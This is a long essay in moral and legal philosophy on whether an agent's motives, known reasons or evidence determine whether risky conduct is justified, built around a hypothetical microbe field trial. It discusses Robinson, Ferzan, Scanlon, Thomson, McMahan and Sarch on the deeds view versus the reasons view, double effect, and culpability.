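Simons notes that "insufficient concern" could describe someone's attitude or merely label acts whose risks outweigh the reasons for them. He finds that the authors mostly use it as a label. In their example, Darla plays Russian roulette with Abe. She is very fond of him and would be devastated by his death, but she shows insufficient concern by pulling the trigger. If Darla can show insufficient concern despite her affection, then an owner whose risk was worth taking need not show it just by being cold.

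Sarch (2017) supports a similar limit in *Who Cares What You Think?*, arguing that bad attitudes make someone criminally culpable only if they are properly manifested in action, though he thinks that theories based on insufficient concern have trouble explaining why. It is hard to say when an action manifests an attitude. The indifferent owner ran the same trial, with the same precautions, as an owner who cared. Edwards would reply that running a trial one would have run anyway, for a prize, does show how little the town's safety counted.

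Bad motives can still count against someone under the jury instruction, because the instruction allows for reasons with negative force. "Deeds and Reasons" sorts reasons into evil ones, antisocial ones, trivial ones that leave culpability unchanged, decent ones that reduce it, and ones weighty enough to justify the act. In its example, Frankie drives carefully to the house of someone she means to murder. The paper concludes that the driving itself is reckless, since even careful driving carries some risk and her only reason for taking that risk is evil.

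### What Simons objects to

Simons objects that the instruction gives jurors "absolutely no guidance" about which reasons justify a risk, though he does not attack the idea that known reasons should count. The authors suggest that legislators could fix the weights of different interests and reasons in advance, and that the code could include a commentary. Simons thinks that doing this properly might make the new system at least as elaborate as the codes it was meant to replace.

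This hardly matters for the indifferent owner, because the treatment's benefits outweigh the danger whatever the prize is worth. But if an owner's trial offers only commercial gain, jurors would have to decide whether profit is a trivial reason or a decent one, with no basis for deciding.

Simons's examples show how far known benefits can excuse a bad motive. He adds to Frankie's story that she drives instead of cycling so that she can drop a friend at a shop on the way. He thinks even this small benefit probably makes the driving justifiable. He also discusses a man who gives his hated aunt a plane ticket, hoping the plane will crash. The flight is no more dangerous than any other and the aunt would be glad of the trip, so the gift may well be justified despite his motive.

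The aunt's case is a poor comparison for the field trial, however, because she benefits from the flight and would accept its tiny risk. Simons treats consent, including the consent people would give if asked, as a different kind of consideration from the size of the benefit. The townspeople have not agreed to the trial, and most will never need the treatment.

Simons also doubts that the weighing is simple arithmetic. In an example he borrows from the legal theorist Leo Katz, a driver is rushing sick passengers to hospital. It seems worse to knowingly run over one pedestrian to save five passengers than to take a 20 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian to save one, although the ratio of benefit to harm is five to one in both cases. If Simons is right, the thousand-to-one ratio in the field trial does not settle whether its risk is justified, even for an owner who knows all the figures.

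Lawford-Smith calls the theory "utterly impractical", because defendants have every incentive to say that they thought the danger small and their reasons good, and nobody can check. Counting reasons the defendant knew of, whether or not they moved him, eases this problem a little. An owner who has read a report usually leaves evidence of it in emails and minutes, while there may be no evidence of what moved him. But counting known reasons also makes a justification easy to obtain. A firm that wanted only the prize could commission a report on the possible benefits, circulate it to the board and carry on as before.

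### Negligence in tort

In civil claims for negligence, courts weigh the usefulness of the conduct with even less attention to motive. American courts often refer to the formula that Judge Learned Hand announced in *United States v Carroll Towing Co* (1947). As Simons sets it out, people should take a precaution if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the injury, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

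*B* < *P* × *L*

The burden includes any benefits that the precaution would sacrifice. In the field trial, the precaution would be to cancel, which would avoid 0.1 expected deaths but give up 100 expected lives saved, so the formula does not require cancelling. The calculation does not include the owner's reasons for going ahead.

English judges have sometimes spoken of the defendant's "end". In *Watt v Hertfordshire County Council* (1954), a fire crew rushed to free a woman trapped under a heavy vehicle. Their lorry carried a jack but had no means of securing it, and the jack slipped and injured a fireman, who sued and lost. Lord Justice Denning said that courts must balance a risk against the end to be achieved, and that the commercial end of making a profit is very different from the human end of saving life. He was describing what the journey was for, so his test is not the reasons view,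 though it sounds similar. No one asked whether the officer who sent the lorry cared about the woman. Denning's contrast also does not settle the case of a business that will save lives by making a profit.

Tort judges have less need to consider motives because they decide who should pay for an injury, not who deserves condemnation. Their practice therefore gives only limited support to the deeds view of crime.

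### The German debate about careless offences

Most German criminal lawyers think that a person who intentionally injures somebody is fully justified only if a "subjective element" is present. At a minimum, the person must know the facts that justify the act, and many writers add that he must act because of them. German lawyers disagree about whether the same applies to someone who causes an injury through carelessness.

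A typical example is a man who carelessly lets off a gun while cleaning it and wounds a visitor who, unknown to him, was about to shoot him. Those who would drop the subjective element here divide the wrong in an offence into a bad result and bad conduct. They argue that, because of the visitor's attack, wounding him was not a bad result in the relevant sense. That leaves only a careless attempt, which German law does not punish, so the man goes free. Opponents answer that he broke his duty of care without knowing he was in danger, and that luck should not justify that.

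The argument for acquitting him resembles Robinson's treatment of the unknowing agent, except that it leaves no lesser charge. The same argument would not always help the owner of the field trial, because German lawyers divide what English speakers call recklessness in two. Someone who sees a danger but seriously trusts that nothing will happen is careless, while someone who accepts the possible deaths and goes ahead has a form of intent, which makes the subjective element necessary. The verdict on the unknowing owner could therefore depend on whether she had trusted that the microbe was safe or had resigned herself to the chance that it was not.

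## Whether a risk is judged by the facts, the evidence or the agent's beliefs

The deeds view judges conduct by the facts, which makes risk a problem for it. Robinson saw this problem himself and wrote that there would be no risk for an observer who knew everything, because the harm either will occur or will not. The owner's trial, for example, will either kill people or not, whatever she believes about the microbe. The 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident exists only for people who don't know how the trial will turn out.

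If the facts include everything that happens later, there are no odds to weigh under the deeds view. It would prohibit every risk that ends in harm and no others, as Kimberly Ferzan points out in *Will the Real Paul Robinson Please Stand Up?* (2012). A drunk driver who got home without hitting anybody would have followed the rule, even though a careful driver who hit a child would have broken it.

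An English lodger named Parker once relied on this sort of reasoning. In Stark's (2019) slightly embellished version of the case, in *The Reasonableness in Recklessness*, Parker set fire to a sofa in a semi-detached council house, hoping that the council would rehome the tenant. He believed that the neighbours in the adjoining house might be home and might die. They were out, so he argued that he had never endangered their lives.

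Stark thinks the law should reject this argument. People often can't know in advance whether anyone is in harm's way, and guilt would depend too much on luck if it depended on where the neighbours happened to be. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance that they were at home, and a 50 per cent chance that the fire would kill them if they were. Parker then imposed a 5 per cent chance of death. He needed that figure when deciding whether to light the fire, even though someone who knew where the neighbours were would have no use for it.

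### Facts, evidence and beliefs

Many philosophers now sort these judgements using three terms from Derek Parfit's *On What Matters*, quoted in *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* in The Philosophers' Magazine. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense when it would be wrong if our beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense when it would be wrong if we believed what the available evidence gives us decisive reasons to believe, and those beliefs were true.

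For risks, the beliefs that matter are about chances. The scientists' evidence gives the owner decisive reason to believe that an accident is very unlikely, but not that no accident will happen.

The legal philosopher Victor Tadros brought Parfit's terms into the debate about self-defence. Suppose an attacker tries to shoot a man, neither of them knows the gun is unloaded, and the man injures the attacker to stop him. In *Causation, Culpability and Liability*, Tadros thinks the man wrongs the attacker in the fact-relative sense but not in the evidence-relative sense.

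The level of risk in a single act can differ from each of the three standpoints. Ferzan imagines Alice speeding through a junction at 100 miles per hour. She hits nobody, so on all the facts no harm was coming. She is distracted and may believe the danger is slight. But a school bus is approaching that any attentive driver would have seen, so on the evidence the danger is grave.

We might not need three senses of "wrong" to say this. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, one could keep a single sense and specify what the act is wrong *given*, such as the facts or what the agent knew. But a limited set of facts never seems to settle what someone ought to do. A promise made under duress may not be binding, for example, so knowing only that someone promised doesn't settle whether she ought to keep her word. This is less of a problem for risks, because we can also have evidence of how likely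 the missing facts are. If the owner knows how often seals like the one on her tank fail, she can decide what to do without knowing whether hers is sound.

### Alex, Darryl and Ellen

Ferzan uses the standpoints to argue that Robinson contradicts himself. She gives three cases.

Alex is driving a friend who suddenly turns green and vomits. He thinks her life is in danger, so he speeds to the hospital and runs a red light, but she only has a bad hangover.

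In a case Ferzan discusses, Darryl shoots Carl just as Carl raises a knife to throw at him. Carl would have changed his mind and not thrown it. Ferzan stipulates that we can know this, perhaps because Carl has relented before or kept a diary.

Ellen is jogging at night when a stranger runs up behind her and grabs her arm. She stabs him. He was trying to return the keys she had dropped.

Alex, Darryl and Ellen each do what a reasonable person would have done, but each is wrong about the facts, and none of them does any good on balance. Yet Ferzan finds that Robinson's principles clear Alex and Darryl but only excuse Ellen. Alex does not create a prohibited risk, because Robinson defines such risks by a reasonable person's standard of care. Darryl is justified because Robinson thought it unfair to make a defender wait and bear the risk that his attacker will not relent. Ellen's reasonable mistake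 doesn't justify her, because Robinson says justification depends on what was really happening.

Ferzan concludes that Robinson must either accept that a rule of conduct can permit reasonable but mistaken acts, including Ellen's, or accept that Alex and Darryl have broken the rule too.

### How a defender of the deeds view could reply

In his paper on prohibited risks, Robinson suggests an answer by distinguishing an omniscient observer from one who knows everything a human being can know. He lists free will among the things nobody can know, and his examples treat present facts as fixed. In one, a law professor takes his children to a conference in Tel Aviv after watching alarming television reports, and learns on arrival that all the violence is in Ramallah. Robinson says the professor never put his children in danger but only thought he had.

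Someone who holds the deeds view could therefore judge acts by the facts that exist at the time, and use probabilities only for what is still undecided. The stranger was already returning the keys, so Ellen has only an excuse. Carl had not yet decided whether to throw the knife, so there was a real chance that he would, and Darryl is justified. Alex's friend was only hungover, so Alex too has only an excuse. This approach means rejecting the verdict on Alex that Ferzan draws from Robinson's definition, but it removes the inconsistency, and Alex would presumably still avoid punishment.

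The diary causes some difficulty because, if it exists and shows that Carl always relents, it is a present fact that makes Darryl's shot look less necessary, even though Darryl could not have read it. A deeds theorist might accept that the diary counts in this way.

This reply is harder to accept when applied to research. Whether the microbe can treat the disease depends on its biology, which is settled before the trial begins. The scientists' figure of 1 in 10 measures their ignorance of that biology. An accident might likewise depend on a crack that is already in the seal. If we judge the trial by present facts, a microbe that can't work has no benefit to weigh against the danger, even though nobody could have found that out without running the trial. This makes the standard useless for deciding which experiments are worth their dangers.

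A deeds theorist would do better to take Ferzan's other option and judge everyone by the evidence. Ellen is then justified, and so is the police officer fooled by a toy gun. Robinson would not welcome this, because he wanted to tell the public that such people had done the wrong thing. But this standard takes proper account of the odds in the field trial, and a court could still say that people should not stab a man who is returning their keys.

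### Which information counts, and whether it must move the agent

Ferzan thinks that anyone who takes this option has become "a reasons theorist in disguise". That is true in her sense of the term, which covers anyone who thinks a reasonable but mistaken belief can justify an act. In a footnote she recognises a separate dispute, between Robinson and Fletcher, about whether the agent must also act for the right reason. In this report, the deeds view and the reasons view are the two sides of that second dispute.

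People can combine answers to the two questions in any way. Gardner judges a risk by the facts and also considers the agent's motive. Under Alexander and Ferzan's jury instruction, jurors judge the risk by the agent's own beliefs about the odds, but they also count reasons that did not motivate him.

A deeds view can therefore be evidence-relative. On this version, conduct is justified if, on the evidence available at the time, the considerations in its favour outweigh those against it, whatever the agent wanted. The indifferent owner is justified on this view, because the odds in the scientists' report strongly favour the trial and the owner's motive does not change them.

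Philosophers of moral obligation have had to separate the same two questions. W. D. Ross asked what I owe you if I borrow your book and promise to return it by Friday. I might have a duty to get it to you, to try to get it to you, or to do whatever is most likely to get it to you. In his early work, Ross objected that a duty to try, and probably a duty to do what is most likely to succeed, would require me to act from a particular motive, and he thought no duty could require that.

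Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, calls this objection a red herring and notes that Ross himself later saw that a person can set out to produce a result from any of several motives. Zimmerman prefers the third answer, which he derives from what he calls the Prospective View. If I pack the book carefully and post it in good time, I do what I ought to do according to the Prospective View, even if my only motive is to impress the postmistress.

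### The field trial from each standpoint

Suppose that the field trial goes ahead with the usual odds and precautions, and that the scientists' report counts as available evidence. It could turn out in any of these ways:

- An accident kills 100 people, and there is no treatment.
- The trial yields the treatment, which saves 1,000 people, and nobody is hurt.
- Nothing happens.
- An accident kills 100 people and the expected treatment fails, but the data lead to a cure for an unrelated disease. The cure saves 1,000 people, and nobody could have foreseen it.

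The table compares lives only, and sets aside whether the townspeople's lack of consent rules out the trial.

| What happens | By all the facts | By the available evidence | By the indifferent owner's beliefs | By the unknowing owner's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 die, no treatment | Not justified | Justified | Justified | Not justified |
| Treatment, nobody hurt | No harm to outweigh | Justified | Justified | Not justified |
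| Nothing | No harm to outweigh | Justified | Justified | Not justified |
| 100 die, unforeseeable cure | Justified | Justified, but not by the cure | Justified, but not by the cure | Not justified |

Only the verdicts in the first column depend on how the trial turns out. The owner who acts for the sake of the treatment has the same beliefs about the odds as the indifferent owner, so she would get the same verdicts.

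If the risk is judged by all the facts, the benefit matters only in the last case, where the trial both kills people and produces the expected treatment. If the treatment arrives and nobody is hurt, there is no harm for it to outweigh. The original odds of the last case were only 1 in 10,000, so a view that looks only at the facts would almost never weigh the benefit against the danger, which is the comparison the firm wants to rely on.

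Steinhoff's objection about necessity applies here too, since someone who knew all the facts could make the treatment without running the trial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) discusses a victim who could escape his attacker through a hidden trapdoor but has no evidence that it exists. According to the entry, the trapdoor plausibly does not make his use of force unnecessary. Likewise, a safer test that nobody had reason to think of should not count against the firm.

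The evidence-relative verdict is hardest to accept in the first case, where the firm would have to tell 100 families that the risk was justified. The firm can still owe them something even if it was. According to the same encyclopedia entry, innocent people harmed for the sake of a greater good keep their right not to be harmed, which helps explain why many think they are owed compensation.

The facts may also affect what the townspeople can do to protect themselves. Jeff McMahan imagines a conscientious driver who loses control of a well-maintained car and is about to kill a pedestrian. Her driving was permissible on the evidence but not on the facts. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill her to save himself, since she chose to do something she knew was risky and it is fairer for her to bear the harm. Critics reply that a foreseeable risk and extraordinary bad luck are not enough to make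 her lose her right to life. If McMahan is right, people could forcibly stop a trial that was about to kill them, even if the owner was justified in starting it.

### What a lucky benefit can justify

Suppose the report had given the trial only a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a treatment, too low to justify the danger. The owner runs the trial anyway, nobody is hurt, and it produces a treatment. She points to the 1,000 people who are alive because of it.

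Ross once accepted a similar defence. He held that if I pack your book carelessly and it happens to reach you, I have done my duty, and that if I pack it carefully and it gets lost, I have not. He admitted this was "curious" but thought it tolerable, because my conduct could still be morally bad in the first case and good in the second. He later abandoned the view.

The best-known argument against judging obligations by the facts comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor's patient has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug B will partly cure him. One of drugs A and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but her evidence doesn't favour either possibility. Suppose we value a complete cure at 100, a partial cure at 80 and death at −10,000. Multiplying each value by its probability gives:

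- drug B: 1 × 80 = 80
- drug A or drug C: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−10,000) = −4,950

A conscientious doctor would prescribe drug B, even though she knows that one of the other drugs is certain to be better. On the objective view, only the facts matter, so she knows that prescribing drug B is wrong. Holly Smith explains in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* that this seems to refute the objective view, because conscientious people do not deliberately do what they believe is wrong.

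The objection isn't decisive. Peter Graham, who tentatively defends the objective view in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* (2021), thinks a conscientious person would choose a minor wrong to avoid the risk of a much graver one. In *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), a blog post about Graham's book, Richard Yetter Chappell suggests that the two sides hardly disagree, because the conscientious doctor ultimately cares about what is really best for her patient, and the way to pursue that is to choose sensibly on her evidence.

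Both sides can therefore advise her to prescribe drug B. If she prescribes drug A on a whim and it cures the patient, he is better off than he would have been with drug B, and we can be glad. But she still took a 50% chance of killing him to treat a skin complaint, and nobody would advise another doctor with the same evidence to do the same.

The lucky owner is in the same position. If 100,000 firms ran a trial with her odds, we would expect about 100 accidents, killing 10,000 people, and one treatment, saving 1,000. The successful firm could truthfully point to its treatment, even though such trials would kill ten people for every one they saved.

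The legal theorist Re'em Segev gives a reason for keeping both kinds of judgement, as Barbara Levenbook explains in her review for Jotwell. The ideal standard depends on the facts, so a nurse should encourage a patient to drink from a cup if it contains medicine but not if it contains poison. But a nurse who isn't sure what is in the cup also needs to know what to do, and Segev thinks the answer depends on what she justifiably believes.

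On this division, the owner's trial turned out better by the ideal standard than calling it off would have, but it was still a bad decision. The lucky result can justify what people do next, because the evidence has changed now that the treatment exists. A hospital can use the treatment without pretending that the trial was a reasonable risk.

A benefit that nobody could have foreseen supports the decision even less, because nobody could have included it in the odds. But an owner can sometimes foresee that *something* useful may turn up without knowing what. If one in fifty comparable trials had produced an unexpected treatment, she could cite that rate in advance. She would also have to count how often such trials had produced unexpected disasters.

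### Whose evidence

The unknowing owner never read the scientists' report, so whether she is justified on an evidence-relative deeds view depends on which evidence is "available" to her. A report lying on her desk counts in her favour if available evidence includes whatever she could easily have found out, but if it includes only what she has taken in, she has no justification. Her motive would still be irrelevant, since an owner who read the report and still wanted only the prize would be justified.

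Zimmerman eventually chose something close to the narrower meaning. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* explains that another of Holly Smith's examples persuaded him. A doctor named Harry must immediately choose one of three options. Any of them might cure his patient, but the patient might lose a foot with one, his left hand with another and his right hand with the third, which would be worst. Harry's evidence implies exact odds that he has no time to work out. A reliable colleague tells him that, given those odds, the option that endangers the foot is not the best choice. A conscientious doctor would still choose it, because he doesn't know which of the others is better and both could do more damage. Zimmerman concluded that only justified beliefs the agent has actually formed should count.

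The reviewer objects that if our obligations depended on our evidence or beliefs, gathering evidence would change them, when it seems to reveal them. On that view, someone who completely forgot that he had borrowed a book might have no duty to return it.

If the risk of a dangerous activity is judged only by what the owner has learned, she can improve her position by leaving a safety report unopened. Judging it by what a conscientious owner would have found out prevents this, but it also credits the owner with good news she never read. Edwards avoids that result by requiring the agent to have reasonable grounds of her own, which makes the justification depend on her reasoning again.

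Judging by evidence also weakens Robinson's argument about people who help or resist. Ferzan describes a woman who reasonably but wrongly thinks she is under attack, and a bystander, Donald, who might throw her a weapon. Robinson says Donald should not help, because there is no real threat. On an evidence-relative view, she may be justified in defending herself, but Donald would not be justified in arming her if he can see that the threat isn't real. The law then doesn't give the public the single verdict on her conduct that Robinson wanted, but Donald doesn't need that verdict to decide what to do, since he can see that nobody is attacking her.

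## Whether motives change the act or only our judgement of the agent

On a deeds view that goes by the evidence, the owner of the field trial should study the scientists' odds and can ignore her own motives. The moral philosophers Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon think much the same is true of moral decisions in general. They write about what is *permissible*, meaning what a person may do. For conduct that endangers others, this is close to what is justified. They hold that a person's intentions seldom affect whether an act is permissible, though they often affect what we should think of the person.

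### Deciding by the facts

Thomson imagines a pilot in a just war who asks whether he may bomb a military target beside a children's hospital. Destroying the target would help win the war, but so would the terror spread by the children's deaths. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, quotes Thomson's scorn for the answer that it depends on which of these effects the pilot would be aiming at. She asks whether anyone can really think that he should decide by "looking inward", and thinks he should look at the target and the hospital instead.

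Another of Thomson's cases concerns a dying patient in great pain. The only drug that will relieve the pain will also kill him, and he wants it. His doctor dislikes him and relishes the thought of his death. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon agrees with Thomson that although the doctor's malice is a serious moral fault, the patient should not have to wait until a kinder doctor comes on duty.

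Scanlon thinks that people who disagree with him confuse two uses of moral principles. We use principles to decide what to do and, afterwards, to criticise how somebody decided. Suppose a man breaks a promise for profit. A critic can truly say that he was wrong to treat his own profit as a good enough reason. But while he was deciding, what counted against breaking the promise was that he had made it, not that he would be acting for money.

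Scanlon explains the bombing in the same way. Destroying a munitions plant can justify some civilian deaths, but frightening the public cannot. A raid that only kills civilians is therefore wrong because nothing justifies the deaths. A raid that destroys a plant and also terrifies the country is permissible only if destroying the plant would justify it on its own, whatever the commander hoped to achieve. Scanlon limits which benefits can justify an act, but the limit does not depend on the agent's motive. If a new treatment is the kind of benefit that can justify endangering a town, it counts equally whether the owner is indifferent to it or longs to cure people.

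Scanlon leaves open whether an intention can ever itself make an act wrong, but he describes cases where intentions matter indirectly. In one, a politician tells a friend about her election strategy, unaware that the friend means to stand for the same post. The friend ought to stop her, because she would not talk so freely if she knew. The townspeople could have a similar complaint if they agreed to the field trial only because the firm told them it was looking for a treatment. The owner's real motive would then matter a great deal, because they would have consented on a false basis.

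### What defenders of double effect reply

In much traditional morality, however, motives can affect whether an act is permissible. According to the doctrine of double effect, people may sometimes bring about bad effects, even the deaths of innocent people, if these are unavoidable and proportionate side effects of pursuing a good end. But they may not intend the bad effects, either for their own sake or as a means. So a pilot may drop bombs that will also kill children if he wants to destroy the target, but not if he wants to kill the children, even though the same bombs would fall in the same place.

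McMahan defends the doctrine, though he admits that it has become a minority position. While he was an editor of *Ethics*, younger philosophers submitted papers that dismissed it in a footnote. He replies to Thomson that people who care about acting permissibly usually decide what they may do before they form an intention, so they would learn little by examining their intentions. But a pilot who already intends to kill the children can ask whether he may drop the bombs *for that reason*, and Thomson herself agrees that the reason cannot justify killing them.

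Scanlon also argues that the question of what people may do covers only what they can choose, and that nobody can choose what to see as a reason. McMahan replies with the example of a man who could easily save a stranger's life. The man cares nothing for her and would gain nothing by saving her, so her need is the only reason he has, and he cannot see its force. If Scanlon were right, it seems that the man could not choose to save her and so would have no duty to, which is absurd. McMahan thinks we can condemn him for not having deliberated enough to see the reason. A defender of Scanlon might reply that the man can still choose to save her, even if he does so only because somebody tells him that he must.

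The argument against double effect is weakest when it relies on what the victims can complain about. Frances Kamm, who sides with Thomson here, says that the children's deaths are no worse for them under one pilot than under the other, so the bad intention gives them no objection to the act. McMahan tests this with a man whose enemy is about to murder him. You could save him only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, so you are allowed not to. The man's organs would save several other people. Most people think that you may not shoot him yourself to stop the enemy from damaging the organs, even though he would die a moment later anyway.

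Thomson and Kamm both accept that killing is often worse than letting die. McMahan's example suggests that this difference, too, can matter when the victim is no worse off. If so, Thomson and Kamm cannot dismiss intentions merely because they make no difference to the victim. But they can reply that you don't need to examine your motives to know whether you would be killing someone, so the comparison only partly supports McMahan's argument.

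Supporters of double effect have their own trouble saying what a person intends. *Plans and their Accomplishment* describes an eccentric magnate who will give billions to famine relief, saving a million lives, if you enter his zoo at night and kill the first mammal you see. The first mammal you see is the zookeeper. You could plead that you intended to kill a mammal and that its being human was irrelevant to you. Nobody would accept this, but it is hard to state a rule that rejects the plea without also condemning deaths the doctrine is supposed to allow. In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994), for instance, somebody can stop an attacker only with a flame-thrower. Followers of Aquinas would say the defender may intend to disable the attacker and merely foresee that he will die.

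It is also unclear why the difference should matter so much. *Intention, Character, and Double Effect* suggests that we stand in a closer relation to the effects we intend than to those we only foresee, because our actions form us as agents. That might give the pilot a good reason to care about what he intends, but it is less obvious why the children or their parents should care how his actions form his character.

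Even if the doctrine of double effect is right, it gives little support to the reasons view. McMahan says that people must avoid wrongful reasons, not that they must act for the best ones. Someone who refrains from stealing only because he fears prison acts permissibly, though not admirably. None of the owners of the field trial wants anybody to be hurt, and wanting to win a prize is not wrong. To condemn the indifferent owner, one would have to show that a prize is a wrongful reason for endangering a town. Gardner tries to show something like this with his excluded reasons, but it does not follow from double effect.

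### What bystanders may want

Thomson also says that if it really would be wrong for the malicious doctor to give the drug, the patient's friends should be ashamed of wanting her to give it. Walen (2004), in *Permissibly Encouraging the Impermissible*, denies this. In his example, Ben is seconds away from murdering Ana. Charlie knows nothing about Ana and is wavering over whether to murder Ben. Deborah can see all three but has time only to shout. Walen thinks she may shout "Shoot!", even though Charlie would be acting impermissibly.

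McMahan agrees with him about such cases. A commander can send either a well-meaning pilot who would probably get shot down or miss, or a skilled one who wants to bomb the hospital. If destroying the target would justify the children's deaths, McMahan thinks the commander may send the skilled pilot.

These cases support the reply to Robinson that the woman on the hill may help Jack whether or not he is justified. They also show how little one person's bad intention matters for what everyone else should do. McMahan would rather prevent 101 people from falling off a cliff by accident than prevent 100 murders. He would even rather prevent 100 accidental deaths and one broken leg than 100 murders, provided the murderer would not hurt anyone else afterwards. By that standard, if two owners would run exactly the same trial with the same dangers, the town has almost no reason to prefer the one with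 better motives.

### Hanser's two kinds of verdict

Matthew Hanser thinks that Thomson and her opponents are talking about different judgements. We can ask whether a kind of act is permissible, or whether somebody acted permissibly in doing it on one occasion. Driving to the shop is normally permissible, but a man who takes his neighbour's car without asking acts impermissibly in driving there. *Intention and permissibility* (Saemi 2009) explains Hanser's distinction and connects the dispute with Robinson's contrast between deeds and reasons.

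Hanser accepts that intentions do not affect which kinds of act are permissible. But he holds that people *act* permissibly only if they reason their way to the act from something that actually justifies it, and no moral consideration undermines or defeats that justification.

This is close to Gardner's view, and it gives Hanser an answer to the pilot case. We can tell the pilot beforehand which acts are open to him without asking what he wants, and still ask, once he has dropped the bombs, what he dropped them for. Similarly, Hanser could say that a trial with these odds is permissible to run, but that the indifferent owner acted impermissibly in running it.

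Saemi objects that this would make almost anything impermissible if somebody did it for a bad enough reason. A man who believes in voodoo sticks pins in a doll to kill his enemy. He harms nobody, and it sounds strange to say he was not allowed to do it. Thomson's example of Alfred raises the same difficulty. Alfred wants his sick wife to die sooner, so he buys what he takes to be poison, but it is actually the only cure for her disease. Thomson thinks Alfred may surely give it to her.

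Neither example weakens Gardner's version of the reasons view much, because he holds that motives matter only when an act needs a justification. Pricking a doll doesn't need one, and neither does giving a sick woman the medicine that will cure her. Hanser could adopt the same limit. The owners of the field trial would still need a justification, since they put other people in danger.

It is harder to say what Hanser and Scanlon then disagree about. Both could allow the trial to go ahead and still say that the indifferent owner went wrong in how he decided to run it. Scanlon would call this a fault in the agent, while Hanser would call it a fault in the way the owner acted. The choice of words matters only if it affects something else, such as whether the owner has committed an offence.

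In *Explaining Deontic Status by Good Reasoning*, Hlobil still ties permission to reasoning but drops the requirement about motives. He holds that an act is permissible for someone if a good practical inference leading to it is *available* to them. The indifferent owner knows the odds and could reason from them to running the trial, so it seems that he may run it even though he never reasons that way. The unknowing owner could not reason that way, unless unread evidence counts as available.

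### A permissible act and a blameworthy agent

Thomson's remark about the malicious doctor suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. The odds could determine whether the trial was justified, and the owner's motives could determine how much to blame him. The doctor looks like a counterexample to Gardner, Simester and Edwards's assumption that nobody is both justified and culpable, since it seems natural to say both that she was right to give the drug and that there is something vile about her.

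Re'em Segev's *Motivating reasons moral culpability and criminal law* fits this division. He assumes that the morally important facts determine whether an act is right, and he argues that the agent's *final* reasons, the ends for which she does everything else, determine whether she is culpable. A woman who deliberately harms one person to spare another much worse harm, when there is no other way, need not be culpable at all, even if her act is wrong, as long as she treats the lesser harm as a reason against what she does.

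Segev disagrees with Alex Sarch about two arsonists. One accepts $5,000 to burn down a building before midnight, sees a man inside and lights the fire anyway. The other accepts $5,000 to burn the building so that the man dies. Sarch thinks the second is at least slightly more culpable, because he intends the death. Segev sees no difference, since both let a man burn for $5,000. If he is right, a firm that knowingly sacrifices people for money is just as culpable when their deaths are a side effect as when it intends them.

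It does not follow that courts should examine everyone's final reasons, and Segev lists several drawbacks of doing so. Officials can usually find better evidence of what people were immediately trying to do than of why they wanted to do it. People often have several motives, which they may not fully understand, and they would learn to hide the bad ones. Laws about motives would also tend to be vague. Segev adds that motives already matter more in law than its critics suppose, partly through defences, sentencing and prosecutors' decisions not to bring charges.

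One of Segev's examples raises some doubt about the reconciliation. He says that people's reasons for acting help determine whether a risk is unjustified, because a more important reason may justify a greater risk. This could mean that a nobler aim can make a risk acceptable. But, as with Robinson's hospital and explosives club, it could also mean only that more important benefits justify greater risks, which a supporter of the deeds view would accept.

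Sarch separates act from agent differently. He thinks criminal culpability depends on how much disregard for others an action *manifests*, which may be less than the agent feels. In one of his cases, a man diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it will kill one. He knows about the five but does not care about them, and he pulls the switch only because he hates the person on the side track. Sarch thinks the man is highly blameworthy morally but should still have the defence of necessity.

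To explain this, Sarch supposes that the law requires each of us to have something that stops us from breaking it, such as respect for other people or fear of prison. Diverting the trolley was justified given what the man at the switch knew, so there was nothing to stop him from doing. His contempt for human life was a flaw in what should keep him from breaking the law, but that flaw had not yet made a difference.

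In Sarch (2023), *Too Objective for Culpability?*, he works out the idea with numbers. Suppose a theft has a benefit that the law weighs at 1 and harms that it weighs at 10. A thief who hates the owner weighs the benefit at 20 and the harms at only 2. One might measure his culpability by adding up his errors:

- error in what he thinks: (20 − 1) + (10 − 2) = 27

Sarch instead asks for the smallest error that would lead an otherwise law-abiding person to steal. If weights come in steps of 0.1, it is enough to raise the benefit from 1 to 10.1:

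- error that the theft manifests: 10.1 − 1 = 9.1

The thief is therefore culpable to the degree 9.1, however much he hates his victim.

We can apply the same method to the field trial, using expected lives as the weights. A law-abiding owner who accepted the scientists' odds would weigh 100 lives saved against 0.1 lost and go ahead. We need no error to explain why the indifferent owner ran the trial, so he manifests no disregard, although he personally gives the 100 lives no weight. The unknowing owner knows only about the prize. If the prize had a legal weight of 0.01 of a life, she must have made an error of just over 0.09 to think it worth the danger. Sarch would therefore find the unknowing owner culpable but not the indifferent one.

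Edwards would still object that the indifferent owner would have gone ahead even if the trial had no chance of producing a treatment. But Sarch holds that the criminal law should not punish people for what they were merely willing to do. A man who wants to bomb a mosque but has no explosives, and paints slurs on a building instead, is guilty only of painting the slurs. On that principle, the owner's willingness to run a worse trial is not a reason to punish him for the trial he ran.

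Walen objects that Sarch's theory is too objective to be about culpability and is really a theory of how wrong different crimes are. Sarch replies that he never counts more ill will than the offender had, and that some ill will must have helped to cause the offence. This reply is fair for thieves but less convincing for the indifferent owner, whose attitude to the town could be anything from mild neglect to loathing without affecting the result. Sarch can accept this because he is describing only what the *criminal law* should hold against people, and the man at the switch is still contemptible even if the law ignores his motives, as perhaps is the owner.

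### What a motive says about the next decision

Thomson's and Scanlon's examples mostly involve a single act, such as a pilot dropping bombs or a doctor giving a drug. A research programme, however, requires decisions over months or years, and people's motives affect the decisions they have yet to make.

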